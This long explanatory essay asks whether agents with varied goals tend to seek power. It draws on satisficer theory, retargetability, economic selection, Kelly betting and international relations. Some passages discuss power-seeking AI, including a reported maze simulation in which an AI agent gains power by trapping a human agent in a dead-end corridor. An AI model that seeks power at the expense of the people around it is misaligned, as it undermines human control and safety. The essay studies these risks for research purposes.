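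Writers on AI often define a satisficer differently, as an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Such an agent behaves differently from one that maximises a capped goal. Suppose utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips has an expected utility of 10, so the satisficer may accept it. A maximiser whose utility is capped at nine paperclips would value the same gamble at 0.000009. The satisficer can also stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, while the capped maximiser still has a reason to check.

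### Whether a satisficer stays one

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. A maximiser of U always takes the option with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E(U, if a maximiser of U takes over) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U carries on).

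If a satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to succeed, unless other agents punish maximisers.

Readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to become a maximiser. They are right, so "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for many cases. But the satisficer has no reason to avoid it either, since becoming a maximiser also meets its threshold.

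One reader described a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9 because it meets her threshold, so her expected utility is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one before the show to meet her threshold.

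Sally doesn't need to become a general maximiser, though. A single new rule, "refuse the first offer", would also bring her to 9. A satisficer that judged whole strategies instead of single choices would adopt that strategy from the start and wouldn't need to rewrite anything.

The more basic difficulty is that a threshold barely constrains what the agent will do. Suppose a satisficer can meet its threshold by pressing a button. It could press the button and do nothing else, or it could transform the whole planet first, and both plans are equally acceptable by its own standard. It could also build a second machine that gathers resources without limit, and leave that machine running after meeting its own threshold. The definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to do the minimum, although people expect it to.

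*Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) describes agents that do rule out the extreme plan, because they aim to keep expected utility within a range, neither too high nor too low. In its example, three actions yield utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action will be removed at random, and the agent must decide in advance how it would choose between each pair that could remain.

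A maximiser would take 5 over 0, 10 over 5 and 10 over 0, for an average of 25/3, or about 8.3, which is above the required 5. Of the eight possible sets of choices, only two average 5. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, and the other reverses all three choices. Both are circular, like the choices of Omohundro's traveller between three cities, and no ranking of the three actions would produce either. Tossing a coin for each choice also gives an expected average of 5.

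An agent that accepts only options whose expected utility falls within a range may reject the maximiser's choice because its expected utility is too high. A satisficer sets only a minimum, so whenever it has an acceptable option, the maximiser's choice is acceptable too.

The design has weaknesses, as Armstrong acknowledged. An agent that wants an expected utility between 0.8 and 1 could choose an extreme plan that is certain to yield 1 and deliberately add a 10% chance of getting nothing. It might also avoid learning anything new once its expected utility was in range. A reader worried that it would gather resources to raise its chance of staying in range from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong replied that the design allows this but doesn't require it, because the range applies to an expected value, which already accounts for the chance of failure.

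These agents need another rule for choosing among acceptable plans. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) provides one. Its agents score plans on several measures without combining them into a single number, and they aim for expected scores inside a chosen set. They use separate performance and safety criteria to pick a plan. Whether such an agent avoids gathering power depends mainly on those criteria.

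### Retargetable decision procedures

The agents discussed so far all compare expected utility with some standard. Turner and Tadepalli asked which decision rules, good or bad, lead to the tendencies that Turner and colleagues had proved for optimal policies.

A decision procedure can be treated as having a setting, usually a utility function, that determines how likely it is to choose an outcome from group A or from group B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if, whenever a setting makes A more likely than B, swapping the utilities of some outcomes makes B more likely than A. It is retargetable in *n* ways if *n* different swaps do this and no two of them produce the same new setting, even from different starting settings.

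Counting the swaps, as with the two doors, gives B at least *n* times as many settings as A. The proof of this theorem doesn't require the agent to choose well.

The condition holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided that B contains *n* relabelled copies of A and the relabelling leaves the full set of options unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli show that this covers maximisers, agents that always take the worst option, agents that choose better options more often without always choosing the best, agents that draw a few options at random and keep the best of them, and satisficers that pick at random among acceptable options.

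The door example shows that the decision procedure matters little. Outcome *a* is behind door A, and *b*, *c* and *d* are behind door B. The utilities 1 to 4 can again be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. The agent picks one of the four outcomes and goes through the door that leads to it.

| Procedure | Arrangements in which B is more likely | A and B equally likely | A more likely | Average chance of B |
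|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 | 3/4 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 | 3/4 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth 3 or more | 12 | 12 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Draws twice at random and keeps the better | 24 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Picks any outcome blindly | 24 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Always takes *a* | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

In half the arrangements, *a* is worth 1 or 2, so the satisficer in the third row never picks it. In the other half, *a* is one of two acceptable outcomes, so the satisficer picks it half the time. On average, it therefore takes door A one time in four.

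The same fraction appears in the first five rows for a general reason. Let q₁ to q₄ be the chances that a procedure picks the outcome worth 1, 2, 3 or 4. These chances add up to 1. Each value falls on *a* in a quarter of the arrangements, so the average chance of *a* is

(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄)/4 = 1/4,

whatever the four chances are.

The agent in the last row ignores its setting, so no swap can redirect it. Agents that copy what they have seen others do are also hard to redirect by changing a utility function. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability, and picks at random from, say, the best tenth. The theorem covers quantilizers whose base distribution treats all plans alike. But suppose the base distribution describes what people ordinarily do, and gives plans that involve seizing power a total probability of 1 in 1,000. Even if all those plans fall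 in the best tenth, they make up only 1% of it, so the quantilizer picks one only 1% of the time.

An agent may also dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so agents of this kind might still lean towards powerful positions on balance. That assumption is doubtful for a system whose developers have tried to train it to dislike seeking power.

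Thorstad points out that many arguments for convergence assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, which may be false. The retargetability argument needs a much weaker assumption. It still doesn't answer his objection that an agent acts on the values it has, because the theorem counts settings the agent might have had.

The procedures in the table can all reach the outcome they pick. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that pushed one of the two doors at random would take door B only half the time. If the way to *b*, *c* and *d* passed through ten junctions, each with one correct turn out of two, an agent that turned at random would get through once in 1,024 attempts on average.

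Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. After 1,000 steps, far more of the possible screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that picks a final screen blindly and then plays to reach it will almost certainly leave the room. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, explored too poorly to produce an agent that left the room under any of the reward functions they considered, so changing the reward could not redirect it. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better and is probably much easier to redirect. They speculate that training methods generally become more retargetable as they improve, since developers value a method that can teach many different tasks.

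The count also depends on what the agent's utility is about. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless the first is down the ladder. Under most utility functions, an agent that cares about the final screen will go down the ladder, while one that cares only about which move it makes will choose one of the other four and die.

### What an agent will pay for options

The blind picker goes through door B as often as the maximiser does, but it isn't pursuing anything. So if a population of agents usually ends up with more options, this alone doesn't show that any of them is seeking options.

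Economists face this problem too. Simon quotes Gary Becker, who observed in 1962 that people buy less of a good when its price rises under many different decision rules, including irrational ones, because the price changes what they can afford. Suppose shoppers have £12 each and spend a random part of it on tea. On average they spend £6, which buys six packets at £1 or three at £2. They buy less as the price rises, as the theory of maximising buyers predicts, even though none of them compared options.

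The measure of goal-directedness that we adapted from MacDermott and colleagues can be wrong in the same way. If the observer counts the two doors as the agent's options, random guessing gives each a probability of ½. The blind picker takes door B three times in four, so it appears to favour the door with more behind it and scores 0.13. If the observer counts the four outcomes as the options, the blind picker's choices can't be predicted better than by random guessing, so it scores 0. The observer therefore has to know which options the agent was choosing among.

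A penalty for going through door B separates the agents better than a count does. We subtract the penalty from the utility of whatever the agent finds there.

| Toll | Arrangements in which the maximiser pays | How often the blind picker pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 of 24 | 3/4 of the time |
| 1.5 | 12 of 24 | 3/4 of the time |
| 2.5 | 6 of 24 | 3/4 of the time |
| 3.5 | None | 3/4 of the time |

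The maximiser pays only when the best outcome behind door B beats *a* by more than the toll. The blind picker pays any toll, even 3.5, which is never worth paying. A satisficer that accepts only outcomes worth 3 or more after the toll also responds to the price. It takes door B five times in eight at a toll of 0.5, and never at a toll above 1 unless it lowers its standard. A single payment is therefore weak evidence. It is much stronger evidence if the agent pays when it gets something worth the price and refuses when it doesn't.

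An agent that gives something up may be doing so for one particular outcome. A traveller who buys a ticket to Bangkok has shown only that they want to go to Bangkok. Suppose another traveller pays £20 extra for a ticket that is also valid to Cardiff and Amsterdam, and wouldn't pay it if those routes closed. This shows that the traveller pursues options to some degree, though not why, even if there was a better ticket on sale.

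### Planning to plan better

If maximising isn't necessary, something weaker may be enough, and one proposal is planning. A planner imagines a result, uses a model of the world to predict the effects of its actions, and takes actions it expects to bring the result about. When no available action achieves the result directly, the planner can leave its future self in a better position to achieve it, hence the proposal's slogan, "plan to plan better".

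Its supporters argue that all the instrumental goals proposed by Omohundro and Bostrom are versions of this. Staying alive keeps a planner with the goal in existence, and keeping the goal unchanged ensures that the future planner still has it. Knowledge improves the planner's model, and resources and technology give it more actions to choose from. For example, a person walking through a building looks up from their phone before they know where the door handle is. Once they see it, they can plan how to reach it.

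The definition of planning is deliberately broad and includes agents that mostly follow rules of thumb, as long as these lead to much the same actions as explicit planning would. This makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, and supporters concede that the claim may look trivial. One critic replied that an optimal policy could be a fixed table that lists an action for every situation. A table can't get better at planning, but the agent that follows it may still gather resources and avoid being switched off. Another critic pointed out that we could just as well say the reverse, that an agent plans better in order to use more resources.

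These objections are mostly about which instrumental goal is fundamental. A planner can still have reason to acquire things even if it isn't looking for the best plan. A satisficer that wants nine paperclips and has no steel has to get some steel, just as a maximiser would, but it can stop once it has enough. Planning explains why agents gather means to their ends, but not why they would keep gathering when they already have what they need. The supporters themselves say that a planner should stop preparing and act as soon as some obvious action leads directly to its goal.

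### Whether capability makes agents single-minded

An agent might satisfice while it is weak and become more like a maximiser as it becomes more capable. Some writers on AI expect this, but others see no good reason for it. The sceptics' alternative is a homeostatic agent, named after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. It has several drives, each of which switches on when something moves out of bounds and off when the balance returns. For example, when water runs low, the agent gets more, earning money first if it has to, and then turns to something else once it has enough.

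Such an agent may still harm others, for instance by taking their water when it is thirsty. The sceptics argue that its partners can predict this. A maximiser with one distant goal might cooperate with its partners for decades and then turn on them because it had calculated a tiny long-term gain.

Defenders of the usual view reply that a homeostatic agent either tries to make future imbalances less likely, so it is really a maximiser with no natural stopping point, or reacts only to present needs, so it won't be very capable. They add that even a maximiser with a goal as complicated as human happiness, rather than one as simple as paperclips, could pursue it so hard that it destroyed everything the goal left out.

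The sceptics reply that an agent can look ahead without minimising every risk. Suppose one agent acts only if its chance of running out of water this year is above 5%. If it forecasts a 2% chance, it does nothing. A second agent, which wants the chance to be as low as possible, buys another tank to bring it down to 1%, then digs a well, then looks for a way to guard the well. Both agents plan, but only the second always has a use for more resources. But if the first agent's threshold were one in a million, it would probably buy the tank, dig the well and guard it too.

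A second argument against homeostatic agents is that opponents can exploit them. Anyone who knows which signals switch an agent's drives on and off can manipulate those signals, so the agent may do badly in a conflict. The sceptics answer that a maximiser has a similar weakness wherever its model of the world is wrong.

Training may not favour single-mindedness either. If caring about the distant future, beyond what the ordinary drives require, rarely changes the agent's behaviour, training can rarely reward it, so the sceptics expect it to develop weakly if at all. Their opponents answer that a large system trained in this way would probably develop both short-term drives and some concern for the long run. The short-term drives would not favour any option in decisions that matter only in the long run, so the long-term concern would determine those decisions.

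## Competition and selection among agents with different goals

Selection offers a second explanation of why agents with different goals might look alike, besides the argument that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources. Agents that failed to accumulate resources may have died or gone out of business, so an observer never meets them. The remaining population may consist mostly of agents that accumulate resources, even if none of them ever worked out that resources would be useful.

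The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago by car, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the drivers on that road are still moving, and someone who saw only them might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations moved to another road, drivers stranded on the new road would set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change without anyone changing route.

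### Firms that stay in business

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit. Alchian objected that a firm can't do this when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Each option then has a range of possible profits, and the option with the higher average may also carry more risk. A firm has to make a profit to stay in business, but it needn't make the largest possible profit, and it may succeed by calculation, habit or luck. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, who may be performing poorly themselves.

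Selection can change an industry without changing any firm in it. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says it hasn't adjusted its workforce. Firms with fewer workers per machine have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the industry's average number of workers per machine falls. Alchian added that firms also copy what seems to work for others, and sometimes improve on it by copying it imperfectly. He compared imitation, innovation and profit to heredity, mutation and natural selection.

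Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" that firms maximise profit, as Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*. He reasoned that a firm will prosper and expand if it happens to act like a well-informed maximiser, whatever its reasons, so economists can predict what firms do by treating them *as if* they maximised. Stephen Enke had argued in 1951 that this holds at least where competition is intense, because only firms that come close to the best possible result can survive there.

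Friedman's conclusion doesn't follow from Alchian's argument alone. If no firm maximises profit, selection can't produce one that does. Blume and Easley add that the most profitable way of running a firm may depend on prices, which depend on which firms are operating. As the successful firms grow, prices change, and a different way of running a firm can become the most profitable. In some of their models, inefficient firms drive out efficient ones.

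Long survival is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if players left the game to their heirs. To judge whether a firm has lasted a century through skill, an observer needs to know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

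### Order without selection or maximising

Limits on what agents can do are enough to produce some regularities, without selection or maximising. In Becker's model, for example, shoppers who choose at random buy less tea when its price rises. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes a second group in the model, who buy whatever they bought before if they can.

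Suppose tea and coffee both cost £1 a packet and each shopper has £12. The price of tea then rises to £2, and each shopper's budget rises to £18, just enough for six packets of each. A shopper who habitually bought four teas and eight coffees can keep doing so, since that now costs £16. One who bought ten teas and two coffees would need £22, and couldn't afford ten teas even without any coffee. So the heaviest tea drinkers have to cut down, and total sales of tea are likely to fall.

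Israel Kirzner objected that Becker took prices as given and didn't explain how such shoppers could bring them about. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer answer with a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, who replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. When the programs had to stay within their budgets, prices moved close to the level standard theory predicts.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), concludes that such results depend on institutions that stop consumers from spending more than they have and producers from making losses indefinitely. He finds it strange to keep the assumption of maximising after showing that it is unnecessary. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense*, also consider the "as if" defence weak. If random and maximising shoppers produce the same sales figures,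 those figures can't be evidence that shoppers maximise.

### Why wealth maximisers go broke

Even when selection favours wealth, the survivors need not be the agents that tried hardest to maximise it. Suppose an agent repeatedly bets a fixed fraction *f* of its wealth on heads, using a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. In each round, it gains an amount equal to its stake if the coin comes up heads and loses the stake otherwise.

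After a win its wealth is 1 + *f* times what it was, and after a loss 1 − *f* times. Over many rounds, about six bets in ten win. The long-run growth rate per round, measured in logarithms, is therefore

g(f) = 0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives *f* = 0.2. The growth rate is then 0.0201, or about 2% a round.

Each pound staked wins 20p on average, so the agent's *expected* wealth grows by 0.2*f* a round, which is highest when the agent stakes everything.

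| Share of wealth staked | Growth in expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | Loses everything |

Ten rounds with six wins and four losses show why the columns differ. An agent that stakes a fifth of its wealth each round multiplies it by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ = 1.22. An agent that stakes half multiplies it by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 0.71, so it loses more than a quarter of its money even though each bet favours it. *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (Breiman, 1961) reports that, in general, wealth almost certainly grows without limit if the agent stakes less than a critical fraction, here about 39%, and almost certainly shrinks towards zero if it stakes more.

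Suppose a million agents start with £100 each and stake all of it every round. After 27 rounds, about one agent still has money, and it has £13.4 billion. That is close to the group's expected total wealth, but a single agent holds it all. After 50 rounds, the chance that any of the million has money is less than 1 in 100,000. A typical agent that stakes a fifth of its money each round has only £172 after 27 rounds, but it can keep betting and its wealth is still growing.

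An observer who looked at the richest agent at round 27 would conclude that bold betting is profitable, but by round 50 almost certainly only the more cautious bettors would be left.

The rule of staking a fifth comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Kelly found that if a gambler gets an imperfect tip about each result and bets at fair odds, the gambler's money can grow at most as fast as the tips provide information. A tip that is right 60% of the time provides 0.029 bits about a fair coin, enough to double the money about every 34 rounds. *The Kelly Criterion*, a set of online notes, describes the rule as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth and traces the idea to Bernoulli, centuries earlier. In its example, someone who stakes $1 on each of 300 plays can expect to win $60. Someone who starts with $100 and stakes a fifth of their current money each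 time would typically finish with about $42,000.

The survivors therefore look like maximisers of the logarithm of wealth, but an agent could follow the same policy from habit, or because someone told it never to stake more than a fifth of its wealth. The agent whose utility rises in proportion to its wealth stakes everything and goes broke. This is correct by its own standard, because it values a tiny chance of an enormous fortune more than a safe moderate one. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and gets the same number from every tonne of steel, is an example.

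This result depends on the agent having no other income, since a gambler with a salary can lose everything and start again. It also depends on the game lasting long enough, since an agent that bets recklessly is less likely to be ruined in one round than over many.

Firms can face a similar problem. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which the owners want the highest expected total of dividends, with later dividends counting for less. Their best policy is to keep a limited reserve in the firm and pay themselves the rest. A long enough run of losses will eventually use up any such reserve, so firms that maximise expected profit for their owners all fail. A firm that hoarded its earnings would last longer, but its owners would be worse off by their own standard.

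### Which traders end up with the money

In the betting example, the odds are fixed from outside. In a real market, traders set prices by dealing with one another, and one trader's gain may be another's loss. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, study which traders survive in such a market. They start with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, and find that survival there depends only on how accurate traders' beliefs are and how much they discount the future.

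Suppose two traders, Alice and Bob, put all their wealth into tickets every day. Some tickets pay out if it rains tomorrow and the others if it stays dry. The true chance of rain is 60%. Alice believes this and puts 60% of her money on rain, while Bob thinks the chance is 50% and splits his money equally. Alice's wealth relative to Bob's is multiplied by 60/50 = 1.2 when it rains and by 40/50 = 0.8 when it stays dry. These are the same figures as for the bettor who stakes a fifth, so her wealth relative to his typically grows by about 2% a day. After a year she has roughly 1,500 times as much as he does.

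But suppose Alice also spends 3% of her wealth each day, while Bob spends nothing. Her wealth relative to his now shrinks by about 1% a day, and after a year she has about a fortieth of what he has. Selection has favoured the trader with false beliefs because he saves. If Alice's goal was to enjoy her money, she may still have achieved it much better than Bob achieved his.

This is the clearest way selection can produce "maximisers" in the loose sense. The agents that eventually hold most of the wealth will tend to be those that kept reinvesting it, whatever they wanted it for, while those that chose to spend it will have too little left to be noticed. We can't infer from this outcome how common each goal was at the start.

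Attitudes to risk don't affect survival in Blume and Easley's complete markets. This is consistent with the betting example because their theorem applies only when every trader dislikes risk, which excludes a trader who would stake everything. In later work, they showed that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

When markets are incomplete, selection may not favour accurate beliefs. Suppose some traders are much too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Well-informed traders may respond by saving less, since the asset is a poor buy. That choice is right for them, but their wealth shrinks while the optimists' grows. The economist Tarek Coury and a colleague found that, however much traders discount the future, incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never approach the truth.

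### Organisms that don't aim at fitness

Biologists often describe organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, which is roughly their expected contribution to later generations, though few organisms have any idea of fitness. Alchian gives the example of plants that "grow" to the sunny side of a building because leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, not because the plant wants light.

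Animals can accumulate in the same way. The biologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels alone, on liquid food and in cages with bare floors, so that they had never seen a nut or dug a hole. When he gave them nuts, they ate some and tried to bury others. They scratched at the hard floor, pushed the nut down with their snouts and made covering movements with their paws. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn therefore need not be planning for winter. It inherited the habit from ancestors that survived because of it, whether or not they wanted a full store.

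Selection needn't favour habits that maximise the expected number of offspring either, for the same reason that wealth maximisers go broke. Suppose half of all years are wet. A seed that sprouts leaves five seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a seed that stays dormant survives to the next year. If all the seeds sprout, their number multiplies by 2.5 on average, but the first dry year wipes them out. If 37.5% sprout each year, their number multiplies by 2.5 in a wet year and 0.625 in a dry one, so it grows by 56% over one wet year and one dry year, or 25% a year. No other fraction gives faster long-run growth. Dan Cohen published a model of this kind in 1966 to explain why desert plants keep some of their seeds dormant.

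The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that we should describe an organism as having a goal only if its traits evolved to work together towards one overall end, which he calls unity of purpose. It isn't enough for a trait to be an adaptation, because we could say that the trait has a function without treating the whole organism as an agent.

Conflict between genes can break this unity. Some male fruit flies carry a gene variant that disables any sperm lacking it, so nearly all of their offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. These flies produce fewer working sperm as a result. Part of the fly's biology promotes the spread of the variant and the rest promotes the fly's own reproduction, so no single goal describes the whole fly well.

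We could apply Okasha's test to a company. If its sales staff earn commissions by signing contracts that lose money, the company may still grow for years, but describing it as an agent that wants profit, or even growth, would explain little about how it grew.

Competition can also make every organism accumulate something that benefits none of them. Trees in a forest grow tall because a shorter tree would stand in its neighbours' shade. If they all stopped at half the height, each would get about the same light and use far less wood. A tree gains only by being taller than its neighbours, though someone looking at a forest of tall trunks might suppose that height itself is useful.

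### What selection needs

Selection can make survivors look alike only if the agents differ in what they do, their behaviour persists, and the resources they need are scarce.

The betting example shows why each condition matters. If every agent staked everything, there would be no cautious ones to survive. If agents drew a new stake at random in every round, the rich would be those who had been lucky, and we could not predict their next stake from their past success. Scarcity matters because an agent that stakes only 10% also grows richer over time. After 1,000 rounds it typically has less than a hundredth as much as one that stakes 20%, but it disappears only if both need something limited, such as land, and the richer agent can outbid it.

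The conditions hold to very different degrees. Bacteria in a dish meet all three. Firms vary and compete, but they can change their habits quickly. An agent without rivals, like Bostrom's superintelligence, faces no competitive selection, so any tendency to accumulate would have to come from its goals or from the process that produced it.

### Whether rivalry makes states seek power

Political scientists have long disputed whether competition makes states with different aims behave alike. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that it makes all great powers seek as much power as they can get. In his account, no higher authority protects them, and all have some means of attacking one another. They want to survive and think strategically about it, but they can't be certain of one another's intentions. Since the strongest state is the safest, he argues, each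 great power has reason to gain power at the others' expense until it dominates its region, whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship.

Kenneth Waltz started from similar assumptions in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) but reached a different conclusion, which his followers still defend against Mearsheimer. Waltz argued that states seek security and that power is useful only as a means to it. A state that becomes too strong frightens others into combining against it, so a sensible state wants only enough power to hold its position. In the terms used for agents, Mearsheimer's great powers are maximisers in the loose sense, while Waltz's states are closer to satisficers.

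Both give states the same basic goal, survival, and disagree about how rivals will react. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of surviving the century. Successful expansion would raise this to 95%, but if the others form a coalition against it, its chance falls to 60%. Expanding is worthwhile only if the probability *q* of a coalition satisfies

0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q > 0.90,

which means that *q* must be below 1/7, or about 14%. Mearsheimer thinks coalitions often form late or badly, because each threatened state would rather leave the fighting to someone else. Waltz expects them to form much more reliably.

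Mearsheimer supports his view with a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980. The side that started the war won 39 of them, or 62%. These odds are slightly better than those in the betting example, but a state that staked its existence on each of five such wars would still have only about a 9% chance of surviving them all. The count therefore supports limited aggression at most, and only if the gains from winning are about as large as the losses from defeat.

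Mearsheimer argues mainly from what states have reason to do, so his argument is a version of instrumental convergence among rivals. Waltz relies partly on selection. He compares states to firms in a market, where firms that do badly fall behind and others copy the successful ones. After Prussia defeated Austria and France, for example, other European powers copied its general staff. But Waltz also observed that few states disappear, while many firms do. Selection by elimination is therefore much weaker among states, and most of the similarity between them must come from copying or from reasoning about the same dangers.

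Studying only great powers also biases the sample. A state becomes a great power only by gaining power, so such a study will show that great powers sought it, or at least acquired it, regardless of how most states behave. It leaves out states like Switzerland, which has lasted for centuries without trying to dominate Europe.

### Agents with unrelated goals in a maze

A small simulated world can be used to test whether agents with unrelated goals get in one another's way. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) put two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a maze with 31 open squares. Each agent had its own reward function, which assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every combination of the two agents' positions. The two functions were independent, so one agent's goal gave no information about the other's.

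Harris and Suo assumed that an AI would learn much faster than a human. They first worked out the human agent's best policy for each of its possible reward functions while the AI moved at random. They then held that policy fixed and worked out the AI's best response to it. For all 31 × 31 = 961 combinations of the two agents' positions, they calculated a version of Turner and colleagues' POWER for each agent. This measures how well the agent would do from there, averaged over the possible pairs of reward functions.

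Although the two agents' goals were unrelated, their POWER was negatively correlated in every version, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

| How far ahead the agents look | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

In one comparison between short-sighted agents, the human agent stayed in the same square while the AI moved from a corridor to a junction, where it had more options. The human agent's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.653. The agents couldn't block each other in this version, but each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI moved to increase its own reward, it also changed the human agent's reward.

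When the agents couldn't share a square, the effect depended on how far ahead they looked. Short-sighted agents got in each other's way and both lost POWER when they stood side by side, so they had a common interest in keeping apart and their POWER became less opposed. Far-sighted agents' POWER became more opposed, because the maze had a dead-end corridor in one corner where the AI could trap the human agent. The AI had its highest POWER in positions that let it do this, and the human agent had very little POWER when the AI was in them. This advantage appeared quite suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9, which surprised Harris and Suo.

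The design favours conflict in two ways. The human agent learned its policy with an AI that moved at random, then had to keep that policy against one that exploited it. It would probably have done better if it could have responded. Rewards also depended on both agents' positions, so neither agent could pursue its goal without affecting the other, whereas two people who want different things in different places often don't affect each other. The experiments show how rivalry can arise between agents with unrelated goals, but not which agents would survive it, because neither could eliminate the other or take over its resources.

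Harris and Suo had found a similar correlation, about −0.5, on an open grid of nine squares. When the agents had identical goals, however, their POWER was identical, and the human agent did better when the AI had more options. Harris and Suo also tested mixtures, giving the agents identical goals in some trials and independent goals in the rest. The correlation in POWER reached zero when about a fifth of the trials used identical goals. That fraction applies only to this grid and this way of mixing goals, but the result shows that two agents can have somewhat similar goals and still each be better off, on average, when the other has fewer options.

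## Telling power wanted for itself from power wanted as a means

A miser and an investor each start with 100 and earn 10% a year. The miser wants to own as much money as possible. The investor wants to pay for the largest possible school in year 20. Neither spends anything before then, so each has 161 after five years, 259 after ten and 100 × 1.1²⁰ = 673 after twenty. The investor then spends it all on the school, while the miser's balance keeps growing.

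An observer who sees only the accounts can't tell before year 20 whether the investor wants money for itself or for the school. Measuring goal-directedness doesn't help, because if the investor's decisions affect the school only through the final sum, the investor scores at least as high for pursuing money as for pursuing the school.

The difference between the miser and the investor doesn't matter to someone competing with them for a good investment in year 5, who faces two equally determined rivals. It does matter to a builder who hopes for work in year 20, and to anyone who wants the accumulation to stop. The investor would give up the money in return for a large enough school, but the miser wouldn't give it up for a school of any size.

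Waiting until year 20 may be too slow and may not settle the question. An investor whose plans have slipped might keep saving until year 30, and a miser whose tastes have changed might spend everything.

### Many goals behind the same behaviour

Computer scientists study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent that acts well and tries to work out its reward function. The main obstacle, identified in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. They suggested picking the function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a constant reward function, but it can't distinguish the miser from the investor, since saving beats spending for both.

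Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much of an agent's reward function its behaviour leaves undetermined. Their agent takes better actions more often than worse ones, like the model mice in MacDermott and colleagues' measure, and their observer knows how often it takes each action in each state. In a world with *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function consists of *n* × *k* numbers. The frequencies in each state add up to 1, so the observer learns only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves *n* numbers free, one for each state, which correspond to the value the agent places on being in that state, given everything that may follow. Whichever numbers the observer chooses, some reward function fits the behaviour perfectly.

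For the miser and the investor, one of these free numbers is the value of being rich. A single choice shows the problem. Suppose someone keeps a coin 88% of the time and gives it away 12% of the time. In this kind of model, with the agent's randomness set to a standard level, the logarithm of the odds equals the advantage of keeping the coin, which is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The advantage has two parts:

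2 = pleasure of holding the coin now + γ × value of what it will buy next year.

Here γ is the discount rate, as before. If it is 0.5, all three explanations in the table fit equally well.

| Explanation | Pleasure now | Value of next year's purchase | Keeps the coin if γ = 0.5 | Keeps the coin if γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miser | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| A bit of both | 1 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
| Investor | 0 | 4 | 88% | 60% |

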